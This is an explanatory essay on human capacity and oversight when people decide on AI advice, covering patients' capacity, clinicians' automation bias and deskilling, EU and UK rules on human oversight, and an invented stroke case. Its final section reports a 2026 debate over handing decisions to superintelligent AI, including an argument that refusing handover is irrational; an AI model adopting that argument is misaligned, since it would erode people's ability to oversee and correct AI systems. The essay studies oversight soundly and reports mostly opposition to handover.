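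A patient usually has more reason to trust a doctor than a chatbot. She may have known her doctor for years, and she can see whether he listens. He can examine her and notice what she has left out, and he has a licence to lose. A patient who says "I'll do whatever Dr Shah thinks best" can therefore have good reasons for deferring to him, even if she could not defend his advice. With a chatbot, she often has only its fluency to judge by. Even so, Chen and colleagues cite research from 2025 in which a large majority of users followed personal advice from chatbots, even when the stakes were high.

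The public seems to distinguish valid consent from good care. Allen, Hannikainen and colleagues (2025), in *Is Consent-GPT valid?*, showed 376 British adults the same conversation about gallbladder surgery and told them the patient had been talking to a surgeon, a junior doctor or an AI app. In every version, the surgeon checked the consent form before operating. According to Koliou and colleagues, 87.6% thought the consent obtained with AI was valid, but satisfaction was 59.5%, compared with more than 93% for either doctor.

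### Passing only with the tablet

Ruth, a hypothetical 70-year-old patient, has had a poor short-term memory since a stroke. One of her heart valves is failing. Replacing it would probably make her less breathless and help her live longer, but the operation could cause another stroke. The hospital gives her a tablet with an AI system that answers questions using an approved leaflet.

With the tablet beside her, Ruth asks about the operation, explains its main benefit and risk in her own words, and refuses it. She lost her speech for four months after her first stroke, and she would rather be breathless than risk that again. The assessor then takes the tablet away. Twenty minutes later, she knows that something is wrong with her heart but can't remember what the doctors want to do or why it might be dangerous.

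The patient has capacity for this decision. The tablet supplies facts that she cannot remember, and she weighs them herself. That is enough under English law, which requires her to retain the facts only until she has decided. Testing her without the tablet would be like testing a deaf patient without his hearing aid. Patients who have to look at their notes are also considered able to decide.

Now suppose the tablet also recommends treatments. It advises Ruth to have the operation, and she agrees. When the assessor asks why, she reads from the screen that surgery best fits her wish to stay independent. When he asks what independence means to her, she types in the question and reads out the reply. He then resets the system and words the request slightly differently. This time it recommends pills instead of surgery, and Ruth reads out those reasons with the same conviction.

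She has expressed a choice both times, but her answers follow the tablet's recommendations, and nothing she says connects them to her own life. If she cannot do better after he puts the recommendations aside and helps her with the facts alone, she lacks capacity to choose between the treatments. She might still be able to decide whose advice to follow. She has more reason to trust her daughter, who was with her throughout the last stroke, than the tablet. If she explains this, she may be able to appoint her daughter as surrogate, which can take less ability than comparing treatments.

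Many patients will fall between these two versions of Ruth. She might accept the system's comparison but object that it put living longer first, when she cares more about being able to speak. The AI system has done most of the reasoning, but she has corrected the part that matters most to her, which is at least as much as many patients do when they talk to a surgeon.

Her capacity still depends on having the tablet when she needs it. If she agrees to surgery on Monday and has forgotten by Thursday, staff should bring the tablet back and go through the decision again. If she gives the same answer for the same reason, that would be good evidence that the choice is hers. But if she has to make a new decision while the tablet's battery is dead, she may not have capacity until staff charge it.

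## How well do professionals judge AI advice when the decision is theirs?

When a doctor takes bad advice from an AI system, the patient bears the consequences, just as she usually does when she takes bad advice from a chatbot herself. Hospitals try to guard against this by leaving the final decision to the doctor, who can overrule the system whenever she thinks it is wrong. But AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, warns that this safeguard depends on people reviewing AI output effectively and consistently, which they don't always do. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed research in which AI tools sometimes improved clinicians' decisions and sometimes did not.

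A doctor's final say helps patients only to the extent that she can tell good advice from bad. To do that, she needs skill at the task and some idea of when the AI system is likely to be wrong, in addition to the four abilities that give a patient authority over her own treatment.

### When the pair does worse than the AI

A doctor can misjudge advice by following it when it is wrong or rejecting it when it is right. Following wrong advice is a form of automation bias called a commission error. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring, quotes the standard definition of automation bias by Mosier and colleagues, which also covers omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the system failed to flag it. Rejecting right advice may come from a general distrust of machines, known as algorithm aversion, or just from a doctor's confidence in her own first impression.

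Suppose an AI system reads 100 scans and gets 90 right, while Dr Lee, a radiologist, would get 75 right by herself. The table shows what might happen when she sees the AI's answers and makes the final decision.

| | Correct where the AI is right (90 scans) | Correct where the AI is wrong (10 scans) | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Dr Lee alone | 69 | 6 | 75 |
| Dr Lee with AI | 80 | 4 | 84 |

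The AI improves Dr Lee's work, but she also gives up two correct answers because of its advice and rejects ten of its correct ones. Her patients would therefore get more accurate readings if she accepted every answer it gave.

Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *c* the share of its mistakes that the doctor corrects, and *r* the share of its right answers that she rejects. Her veto improves on the AI alone only if

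(1 − *a*)*c* > *ar*.

For Dr Lee, the left side is 0.04 and the right side is 0.10. If the AI were 99% accurate, even a doctor who corrected all its mistakes would do harm overall by rejecting more than about 1% of its right answers. A veto therefore becomes harder to use well as AI systems improve. The formula counts all mistakes equally, though, and catching one missed cancer may outweigh causing several false alarms.

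### Forty clinicians and 200 knees

Researchers in Beijing tested how clinicians use such a veto. They asked 40 clinicians from 20 Chinese hospitals to look for a torn anterior cruciate ligament, a common sports injury, on 200 knee MRI scans. Each clinician read all the scans once with AI and once without, with a 14-day break in between. Whether they used AI first or second was random.

AI raised the clinicians' average accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%. With AI, they still made 290 mistakes in 8,000 readings, and the researchers attributed 132 of these, or 45.5%, to automation bias. In each of those cases, the clinician had been right without AI but gave the wrong answer after seeing a wrong one from the AI.

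The 45.5% is a large share of a small number of mistakes. Without AI, the same clinicians made about 1,020. With it, they corrected 833 wrong answers and changed 132 right ones to wrong. Unlike Dr Lee, these clinicians used their final say well. They did better than the AI, which was right in only about 91% of readings. They ended up with the right answer 97% of the time when they had been wrong and the AI was right, and they followed the AI only 24% of the time when they had been right and it was wrong.

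The clinicians worked in favourable conditions. They had a single question to answer, could check the AI by looking at the scan, and had seen examples of its mistakes beforehand. But they judged their own performance poorly. All 20 clinicians interviewed afterwards denied that the AI had misled them, and one called its mistakes "obvious". A hospital that relies on doctors to report their own automation bias will probably receive very few reports.

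### Advice that is harder to check

Doctors have gained less from AI advice in open-ended diagnosis. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American doctors written cases to diagnose. The median score was 76% for doctors who could use GPT-4 alongside their ordinary resources and 74% for those with ordinary resources only, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 scored 92% on its own.

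The doctors who had GPT-4 must have left a good deal of correct advice unused, but the trial did not establish how. Some may have rejected right answers that conflicted with their first impression, and others may have asked poor questions and never seen the model's best answers. Sánchez (2026) suggests in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the type of task also matters. A radiologist can check a flagged spot by looking at it, but checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. This would explain why the Beijing clinicians beat their AI and Goh's doctors did not, though no trial has tested it directly.

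Qazi and colleagues tested for the opposite mistake. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, they gave 44 doctors in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All the doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. They could choose whether to consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers planted serious errors in the suggestions for three cases.

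| | Unaltered suggestions | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

These averages understate the effect of a bad suggestion, because three of the six cases contained no planted error. If the doctors did equally well on those, their accuracy on the three cases with errors fell by nearly 30 points. About 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so being free to ignore it gave them limited protection.

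The trial compared bad advice with good advice and had no group that worked without AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulation with 223 health professionals that did include a baseline. Correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, but wrong advice made them significantly less accurate than at baseline.

An AI system can also mislead professionals by failing to flag a problem. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking experiment in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined the same 60 mammograms with and without AI. When the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

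All these experiments used far more AI errors than a hospital would tolerate, so they show that professionals are susceptible to automation bias but not how often it harms patients. The MASAI trial in Sweden, which Sánchez also reviews, measured results in ordinary breast screening. Among 105,934 women, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two radiologists, and their reading workload fell by 44%. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common with AI support. The system was accurate and the task was narrow, and the benefits clearly outweighed any automation bias.

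Newer systems give advice while the doctor is still talking to the patient, which leaves less time to check it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) tested a voice-based system of this kind and found signs of overreliance. It also cites a trial, later than Goh's, in which GPT-4 modestly improved doctors' performance on patient-care tasks. Today's models make fewer mistakes than GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are now several generations old, but doctors won't necessarily be better at spotting the mistakes that remain.

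### Fifteen seconds per exam answer

Public bodies also rely on people to check AI output. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI system's marking of university exam answers, and told them that university rules required a person to do this. Each participant had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds per answer.

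Many participants tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier when they concentrated on borderline marks or on areas where they had found the AI tended to mark too generously. The workshops did not measure how many errors participants caught, but a student whose wrong mark was missed would have been told, truthfully, that an expert had reviewed it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) warns that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real means of doing so.

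Thorough checking seems to matter, and fifteen seconds leaves little time for it. *Check the box!*, a 2023 study of AI tools that preselect job applicants, found that how intensively people verified the AI's output affected the quality of their decisions.

### Which remedies work?

Researchers propose remedies for cognitive bias much more often than they test them. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems* (2026) found that earlier reviews mostly recommend remedies without bringing together evidence on whether they work.

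One popular idea is to have doctors commit to an answer before they see the AI's. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), doctors diagnosed a case, answered again after seeing a language model's response, and answered a third time after seeing its reasoning. When the response was biased, their second answers frequently stayed the same or got worse, so answering first did not fully protect them. But an unchanged answer may mean that a doctor sensibly ignored bad advice, and the estimates were extremely imprecise. The experiment also can't show whether the doctors would have done worse seeing the AI's answer first.

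Explanations have done little to help professionals judge AI advice. In the same experiment, seeing the model's reasoning did not reduce the effect of a biased response. In an earlier trial, covered in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, systematically biased predictions cut clinicians' accuracy to 61.7%. Adding explanations raised it to 63.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A fluent explanation of a wrong answer may make the answer more convincing.

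RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy* suggests showing users how confident the system is. The Beijing researchers showed this with a colour code and told clinicians before the test not to rely on low-confidence answers. The AI still misled them most often in a range where its stated confidence was only 25%. However, all the clinicians saw the warnings, so they might have done even worse without them.

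The evidence on training has a similar gap. The doctors in Qazi's trial had 20 hours of AI training and still followed planted errors, so the training did not fully protect them. But as Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the training helped.

A more promising remedy is to withhold the AI's answer when it is likely to do more harm than good. The Beijing researchers used their results to identify 16 scans where this was so, and estimated what would have happened if clinicians had read those scans unaided:

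| | AI always shown | AI withheld on 16 scans | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers spoiled by AI | 132 | 77 | −41.7% |
| Wrong answers corrected by AI | 833 | 806 | −3.2% |
| All mistakes | 290 | 265 | −8.6% |

Nobody repeated the readings to confirm this. The researchers also chose the scans using the same data on which they judged the result, which tends to make a method look better than it is. And the total number of mistakes fell much less than the number due to automation bias. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, a 2026 simulation, found that withholding predictions helped when the human was the better judge but was worse than showing them all when the AI was. Withholding might suit a specialist working with a mediocre system, but it would not suit Dr Lee, who already ignores too much good advice.

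Lighter workloads could plausibly help, but there is even less evidence for them. An editorial on the trial of biased predictions argued that time pressure would probably make such errors worse, and the exam markers' frustration is consistent with that. But none of these experiments compared rushed professionals with unhurried ones.

### Does expertise protect?

Expertise helps people judge AI advice, but an expert's approval doesn't guarantee that the advice is right. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

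| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were good, the three groups performed almost identically. Experience made a large difference only when the advice was wrong, and even then the most experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right. Bad advice from people may have a similar effect. Sánchez cites another experiment in which the same bad advice harmed doctors' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert.

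The Beijing results show the same pattern on a smaller scale. On average, the AI misled sports medicine specialists on 1.6 of the 200 scans and orthopaedic doctors without that training on 4.5. But it also helped the less specialised doctors far more, raising their accuracy from 79.0% to 95.5%, close to the specialists' accuracy without AI (96.5%). The difference in skill would reappear whenever the AI was wrong or unavailable, so these averages don't show that specialists are unnecessary.

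In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* (2026), however, the effect of AI help on 42 doctors did not vary significantly with seniority. But the study included no junior doctors and was probably too small to detect a moderate difference.

### Does the skill last?

If experts are best able to catch an AI system's mistakes, it matters whether working with AI erodes their expertise. The best-known evidence comes from four Polish centres that introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The 19 endoscopists found adenomas in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones. According to The Hospitalist, each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

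The fall is large enough to matter to patients, but the study design cannot show that AI caused it. Patients or seasons may have differed between the two periods. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the centres introduced AI, so the endoscopists may have been busier. The researchers were surprised that centres with the highest starting rates saw the biggest falls. Skilled doctors may have had more skill to lose, but centres whose first rates were high partly by chance would also tend to have lower rates in the second period.

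Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The researchers counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, so their percentages are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
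|---|---|---|---|
| Polish, experienced | 28.4% | Not compared | 22.4% |
| Norwegian, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norwegian, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced Norwegians while they were using it. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found that neither group did significantly better or worse after using AI than before. The experienced group's odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times their earlier odds, with a plausible range of 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish estimate of 0.69 is outside that range, so a loss that large looks unlikely in Norway, though a smaller one is possible.

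Both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Doctors who expect a machine to point out polyps may look less carefully on days when it is off, then recover the habit once it is permanently removed. The experienced Norwegians also gained nothing from AI, so they may never have relied on it. Some of the inexperienced Norwegians did very few examinations in the final phase, and almost two years of ordinary practice could have hidden a loss of skill.

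Neither study tested doctors who had stopped using their skills. All these endoscopists kept doing colonoscopies themselves, and even the least experienced Norwegians had done at least 100 before the study began. The skill gap could be much larger for doctors who stop doing a task because AI does it, or who never learned to do it without AI.

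## What minimum competence should a human need to decide on AI advice?

European law requires people to oversee some decisions that AI systems make or recommend, but it does not specify how skilled those people must be. A hospital therefore has to choose its own standard, and the same doctor could meet one possible standard and fail another.

### What the law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Exceptions include explicit consent. The rule depends on whether a human took part, but it doesn't specify what that human must know or do. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) think most AI systems probably fall outside it because a person is involved somewhere. The people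 affected may then learn very little about what that person did. "Humanwashing" is their word for using the phrase "human in the loop" to make a system look better than it is.

The EU's Court of Justice made the rule on automated decisions harder to avoid when it held in *SCHUFA* that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision (mentioned in Baum and Laux 2026, *Constitutive vs. Corrective*). By analogy, an AI system's medical recommendation might count as the decision if doctors almost always follow it. But the case was about credit, and it did not establish how often a human must disagree with the system.

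The EU's AI Act is more demanding. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively, which includes being able to understand a system's capacities and limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article specifies how many wrong outputs an overseer should catch or how much training is enough.

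Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, argues that a regulator can check whether an organisation appointed and trained someone, but not whether that person could overturn a wrong answer. He adds that this ability "decays precisely when the system is good". Bauer runs a compliance firm, so he has a commercial interest in the problem, but his point is sound. Xie and Cullen (2025), in *Beyond Procedural Compliance*, make the related complaint that current rules assume people can already oversee AI and provide no way for them to learn. They want schools and professional training to teach this skill. Their framework has no finished measure of it, though, so a hospital can't yet use the framework to judge which doctors are good enough.

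The oversight duties do not apply yet. The duties for Annex III uses, such as hiring, credit and education, were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force six days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027. For systems under the product-safety laws in Annex I, including medical device law, the duties start on 2 August 2028. Most diagnostic AI will probably fall under the later date.

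In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". This closes one gap in the European wording, because a person who approves everything without looking is present but not meaningfully involved. The Act lets ministers specify cases that do or do not count as meaningful involvement, but sets no general test of competence. The data protection regulator also insists that human input must be meaningful, but Wilson and colleagues reply that developers and researchers rarely make clear how to achieve this.

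### A stroke at three in the morning

Suppose Dr Novak is the duty doctor at a small hospital. At three in the morning Mr Ellis, who is 68, arrives two hours after his right arm suddenly went weak. A scan shows no bleeding, so a clot has probably caused a stroke. A clot-dissolving drug could prevent lasting disability, but it works less well the longer he waits, and it could cause a fatal bleed in his brain.

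The hospital's AI system analyses the scan and his medical records and advises against the drug. It estimates an 18% chance of a serious bleed, compared with 6% for a typical patient. Dr Novak can see that there is no blood on the scan, but she can't see the pattern behind the estimate or reproduce the analysis. She is free to ignore the advice, and she can call a stroke specialist.

The case and its figures are invented. Some of the standards that could apply to Dr Novak come from published work on overseeing AI, and others extend theories of capacity developed for patients.

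### The patient's standard, applied to a doctor

The least demanding option extends Appelbaum and Grisso's four abilities to anyone who decides on AI advice. Dr Novak would have to understand what the system recommends and what could happen if she follows or rejects it. She would also have to accept that it might be wrong about Mr Ellis and that she can refuse its advice, and then give a reason for her choice.

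A supervisor could test this in a few minutes. The test would catch a doctor who believes that hospital policy forbids her to overrule the AI, and who therefore isn't deciding anything, however well she knows medicine. Dr Novak knows that she can overrule it, so she passes easily.

The problem with this test is that nearly every doctor would pass it. The doctors in Qazi's trial presumably understood that ChatGPT could be wrong and that they could ignore it, and many still followed the planted errors. A low bar is easy to defend for a patient because she bears the consequences of her own choice, but Mr Ellis would bear the consequences of Dr Novak's mistakes.

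The bar could instead rise with the stakes, as on Buchanan and Brock's sliding scale. The main objection to their view is that a patient who falls below a raised bar loses control over her own body. This objection doesn't apply to doctors, who lose nothing comparable. When the person overridden is a doctor, the wrong of overriding a capable person (*A* in the error-cost formula) includes only the harm to Mr Ellis of losing a good decision, so there is much more reason to be strict.

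Dr Novak should need the same competence to follow the AI's advice as to reject it, because withholding the drug could disable Mr Ellis and giving it could kill him. Hospitals may be tempted to question doctors' competence only when they overrule the AI. That would repeat the pattern on English wards where staff assessed patients' capacity only when the patients disagreed with them.

But if Dr Novak falls below the bar, someone else has to decide. When a patient lacks capacity, a surrogate or a judge can take over. At three in the morning, though, the decision might pass by default to the AI system she was supposed to check, or wait for a specialist while Mr Ellis loses brain tissue. The hospital can avoid this by testing its doctors more thoroughly before they go on duty, for example with simulated strokes in which some of the AI's advice is wrong. This is close to Pugh's proposal to assess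 patients more carefully when the stakes are higher.

### Enough skill to catch a mistake

Dr Novak doesn't have to reproduce an analysis to find a mistake in it. Suppose the AI system advised against the drug because Mr Ellis's record lists a blood thinner, but his wife says he stopped taking it in the spring. Dr Novak can catch that error without knowing how the system works. She can also check when his symptoms began and whether the scan is his. But if the estimate rests on a faint pattern in the scan, she can't check it this way.

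Gaube and colleagues describe three levels of effective oversight. In a handover, a person takes over when the AI system fails or reaches its limits. Error detection means finding bad outputs and deciding whether to override them. Synergy, the most demanding level, requires a person to reject bad advice and trust good advice well enough that the person and the AI together do better than either alone.

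The formula for a useful veto, (1 − *a*)*c* > *ar*, shows how much skill is necessary for Dr Novak to improve on the AI system. Rearranged, it becomes

*c* / *r* > *a* / (1 − *a*).

The left side is her probability of rejecting a wrong answer divided by her probability of rejecting a right one, since rejecting a wrong answer in a yes-or-no decision corrects it. The right side depends only on the system's accuracy, *a*, and is the threshold her ratio must exceed.

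| Accuracy of the AI system | She must be more than this many times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one |
|---|---|
| 80% | 4 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 95% | 19 |
| 99% | 99 |

If Dr Novak rejects half of the wrong answers and a tenth of the right ones, her ratio is 5. Her veto would raise the accuracy of an 80% accurate system to 82% but lower that of a 90% accurate system to 86%.

A strong argument for this standard is that it measures whether patients are better off with the doctor involved. But no doctor can meet it indefinitely, since the required ratio rises as AI improves. Wilson and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, in which combinations of humans and AI did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. Where the AI was better than the humans, adding a human tended to reduce performance. A law that required synergy from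 every overseer would therefore disqualify many of them.

A hospital would also struggle to measure the ratio from real cases, because a duty doctor sees too few strokes and often never learns which advice was wrong.

### Conditions beyond medical skill

A skilled doctor can't protect Mr Ellis if the drug is in a cabinet that opens only when the AI system agrees. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, therefore propose four conditions, only one of which is about knowledge:

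| Condition | What it requires | Dr Novak |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | She can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects | Yes, if the pharmacy will release the drug on her order alone |
| Epistemic access | She knows enough about the situation, the risk and how to reduce it | Doubtful, because she can't tell whether the estimate is right |
| Self-control | She can choose any available course and carry it out | Probably, unless she is too exhausted to concentrate |
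| Fitting intentions | She wants to reduce the risk | Yes, unless she follows the AI mainly to avoid blame |

Sterz and colleagues argue that someone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for what happens. The hospital can use this to check its own arrangements. If it would be unfair to blame Dr Novak for a mistake because she had no real choice or no way of knowing, it would also be unwise to rely on her to prevent one. *Don't blame me* (2026) studied people overseeing drones and found that those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between their actions and a crash. The study measured how people felt, but people who feel that way may also pay less attention.

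Sterz and colleagues accept that an overseer may be unsure or even ignorant about some things, provided she knows enough to achieve the purpose of her role. The main difficulty with this standard is that "enough" depends on the context, so two hospitals could agree on all four conditions and still disagree about Dr Novak. She would be easier to defend if she knew how often the system's warnings had been right for patients like Mr Ellis.

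Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions in 2018 for what they called meaningful human control. The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the human reasons that matter in the situation. The *tracing* condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and recognise their own moral responsibility for the results.

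Tracking raises a question that tests of skill leave out. Suppose the AI system's developers built it to minimise bleeding, but Mr Ellis fears lasting disability more than death. If neither the system nor anyone using it takes account of that fear, the advice does not respond to one of the main reasons for giving the drug, even if the system's estimate is perfectly accurate.

Tracing can be satisfied without Dr Novak if the hospital's head of stroke care has studied the system, approved it and accepted responsibility for its use. This arrangement is realistic, since nobody expects every duty doctor to understand every machine. But she is asleep tonight, so her understanding can help Mr Ellis only if it has shaped the instructions that Dr Novak follows.

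### Why approving every decision is not oversight

Requiring Dr Novak's signature on every treatment decision would not guarantee human oversight, according to Baum and Laux. They distinguish two ways a person can be involved. When a human is *in the loop*, the process can't produce a decision without her. When a human is *on the loop*, the process runs without her, but she can change or stop it.

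Requiring Dr Novak's signature means that no decision can go ahead without her. To oversee the system, she must also be systematically prepared to monitor it and in a position to intervene when necessary, so as to substantially reduce the risks it creates. A doctor who clicks "approve" 200 times a night without thinking is not overseeing the system, even though every decision needs her approval. Someone who approves no individual decisions but watches for trouble and can stop the system may protect patients better.

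This is why the AI Act can protect people better than the GDPR. Adding a human approval step can be enough to satisfy the wording of Article 22 of the GDPR, whereas Article 14 of the AI Act requires that the person be able to override the system. Requiring a signature can still help, because the pause gives a prepared doctor a chance to notice a problem, but it doesn't prove that she used that chance.

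Dr Novak makes the treatment decision and is also supposed to catch the AI's errors. Baum and Laux warn that people in this position may lose their critical distance. They also suggest asking whether she could have reached the same judgment independently. She could have worked out that Mr Ellis was having a stroke, but not that he had an 18% chance of a serious bleed. If she repeats that figure as her own opinion, she is endorsing the AI's judgment without providing a second opinion.

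### Competence held by the hospital

Perhaps no single person has to be competent enough to oversee AI advice alone. Gaube and colleagues propose dividing oversight into at least three layers, in which doctors correct individual outputs in real time, developers and other specialists look for patterns across many patients, and compliance staff enforce the rules. In their example of AI that looks for bleeding on head scans, a senior radiologist audits decisions while a clinical safety officer watches for a gradual decline in the system's performance.

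Some mistakes can be detected only across many patients. Suppose the system wrongly advises against the clot-dissolving drug for one suitable patient in 20. If Dr Novak sees ten suitable patients a year, she will meet this mistake about once every two years, and she probably won't recognise it, because nobody can see how an untreated patient would have done on the drug. An audit of 2,000 suitable patients would include about 100 who were wrongly advised against the drug, and the auditors could compare their recovery with that of similar patients who had it.

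Shared competence can also leave nobody responsible. Dr Novak may assume that the auditors have checked the system, while the auditors assume that she will catch anything unusual. Wilson and colleagues quote the researcher Ben Green's warning that oversight policies can let public agencies adopt flawed algorithms and "shirk accountability" for the harm. A hospital that relies on layers of oversight therefore has to specify who does what, and it still needs someone at the bedside who can act on what the others find.

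Bauer would require organisations to promise payment if their human fallback fails, because he thinks a provider can't otherwise prove that the fallback is real. This would at least give a hospital a reason to keep its doctors' skills up. But Bauer knows of no court that has recognised maintaining professional skill as an interest that can justify a payment larger than the client's actual loss.

### Does Dr Novak qualify?

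The table below applies each standard to the invented case. Baum and Laux's definition of an overseer has its own row because someone could meet other standards without any preparation for the role.

| Standard | Origin | Does Dr Novak meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's standard | Extension of the four abilities | Yes |
| Bar that rises with the stakes | Extension of the sliding scale | Doubtful without the specialist |
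| Skill to catch errors | Gaube and colleagues' second level | Yes for the outdated record, no for the pattern in the scan |
| Four conditions | Sterz and colleagues | Probably three of them, with knowledge in doubt |
| Tracking and tracing | Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Possibly, but partly through other people |
| Prepared overseer | Baum and Laux | Only if the hospital has prepared her |
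| Shared competence | Gaube and colleagues | The hospital has to meet this one |

Anyone in the role should meet at least the patient's standard, but meeting it isn't enough. Requiring Dr Novak to reproduce the analysis would be too much, because it would exclude nearly every doctor and make the system pointless, since a hospital buys it to do something its doctors can't.

A better minimum is that the doctor can tell which of the system's mistakes she can catch, and can get help with the rest in time. If the system bases its advice on an outdated record, she should reject that reason herself. If the reason is a pattern in the scan that she can't see, she should call the specialist. Even a doctor who knows the limits of her judgment doesn't meet this standard if nobody answers her call. This proposal combines Sterz and colleagues' conditions with the idea, from supported decision-making, that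 a person's ability includes the help available to her.

The specialist may not be able to reproduce the analysis either, but he has seen many more strokes and may know from the hospital's audits how far to trust a warning like this one. If he has no better basis for judging it than Dr Novak does, calling him delays the decision and adds very little competence.

### The same question for Mr Ellis

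Suppose after the call Dr Novak is willing to give the drug. Mr Ellis can still speak and think clearly, so he has the final say. She tells him that it might save the use of his arm, that it could kill him, and that the hospital's AI system estimates that his risk of bleeding is unusually high, though she can't confirm the figure. He needs only a broad understanding of this. He does not have to find errors in the AI's advice or know how often it is right.

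He could accept the drug because he watched his father live for years after a disabling stroke and would rather risk death. That would be a good reason for him to accept it, but a bad reason for Dr Novak to give it to him if he had not shared it.

Even so, Mr Ellis's low bar depends on other people meeting a higher one. He can refuse the drug but can't insist on having it, so if Dr Novak wrongly follows the AI and never offers it, he loses the choice even though no one has questioned his capacity. She also can't solve her own problem by leaving everything to him. He can decide how much risk of death is worth taking to avoid disability, but she is better placed to judge whether his risk of bleeding is really 18%.

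If the stroke had left the patient unable to understand or communicate, Dr Novak would probably have to decide in his best interests, after asking his wife, if there was time, what he would want. Dr Novak would then be responsible for the medical judgment and for applying the patient's values, and both require more competence than the low minimum required of a patient.

### When the AI judges better

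If Dr Novak's veto makes patients worse off, the obvious response is to take it away. In November 2026, leaders of AI companies publicly debated a much broader version of this idea, that people should hand some decisions to superintelligent AI, meaning AI that far surpasses human intelligence. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article, reported that some employees of the AI company Anthropic thought humanity would, and in many cases should, do so. Supporters argue that once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to hand over control is irrational or even unethical. Similarly, they argue that people should drive much less if self-driving cars prove safer than human drivers.

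Mills also cited Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had said in February that people would want AI to take over decisions on which lives and safety depend. But Amodei had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. According to *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), he opposed handing governance to AI but had mixed views on automating particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He wrote that society should never sacrifice "legitimacy or self-determination" for efficiency or security. According to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), he compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, in which faster decisions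 do not justify giving up self-government. Axios stood by its report.

Amodei's rivals stated similar views. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea", and Amodei used the words "terrible idea" about handing over governance (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). Amodei accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without building anything different, and Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, agreed.

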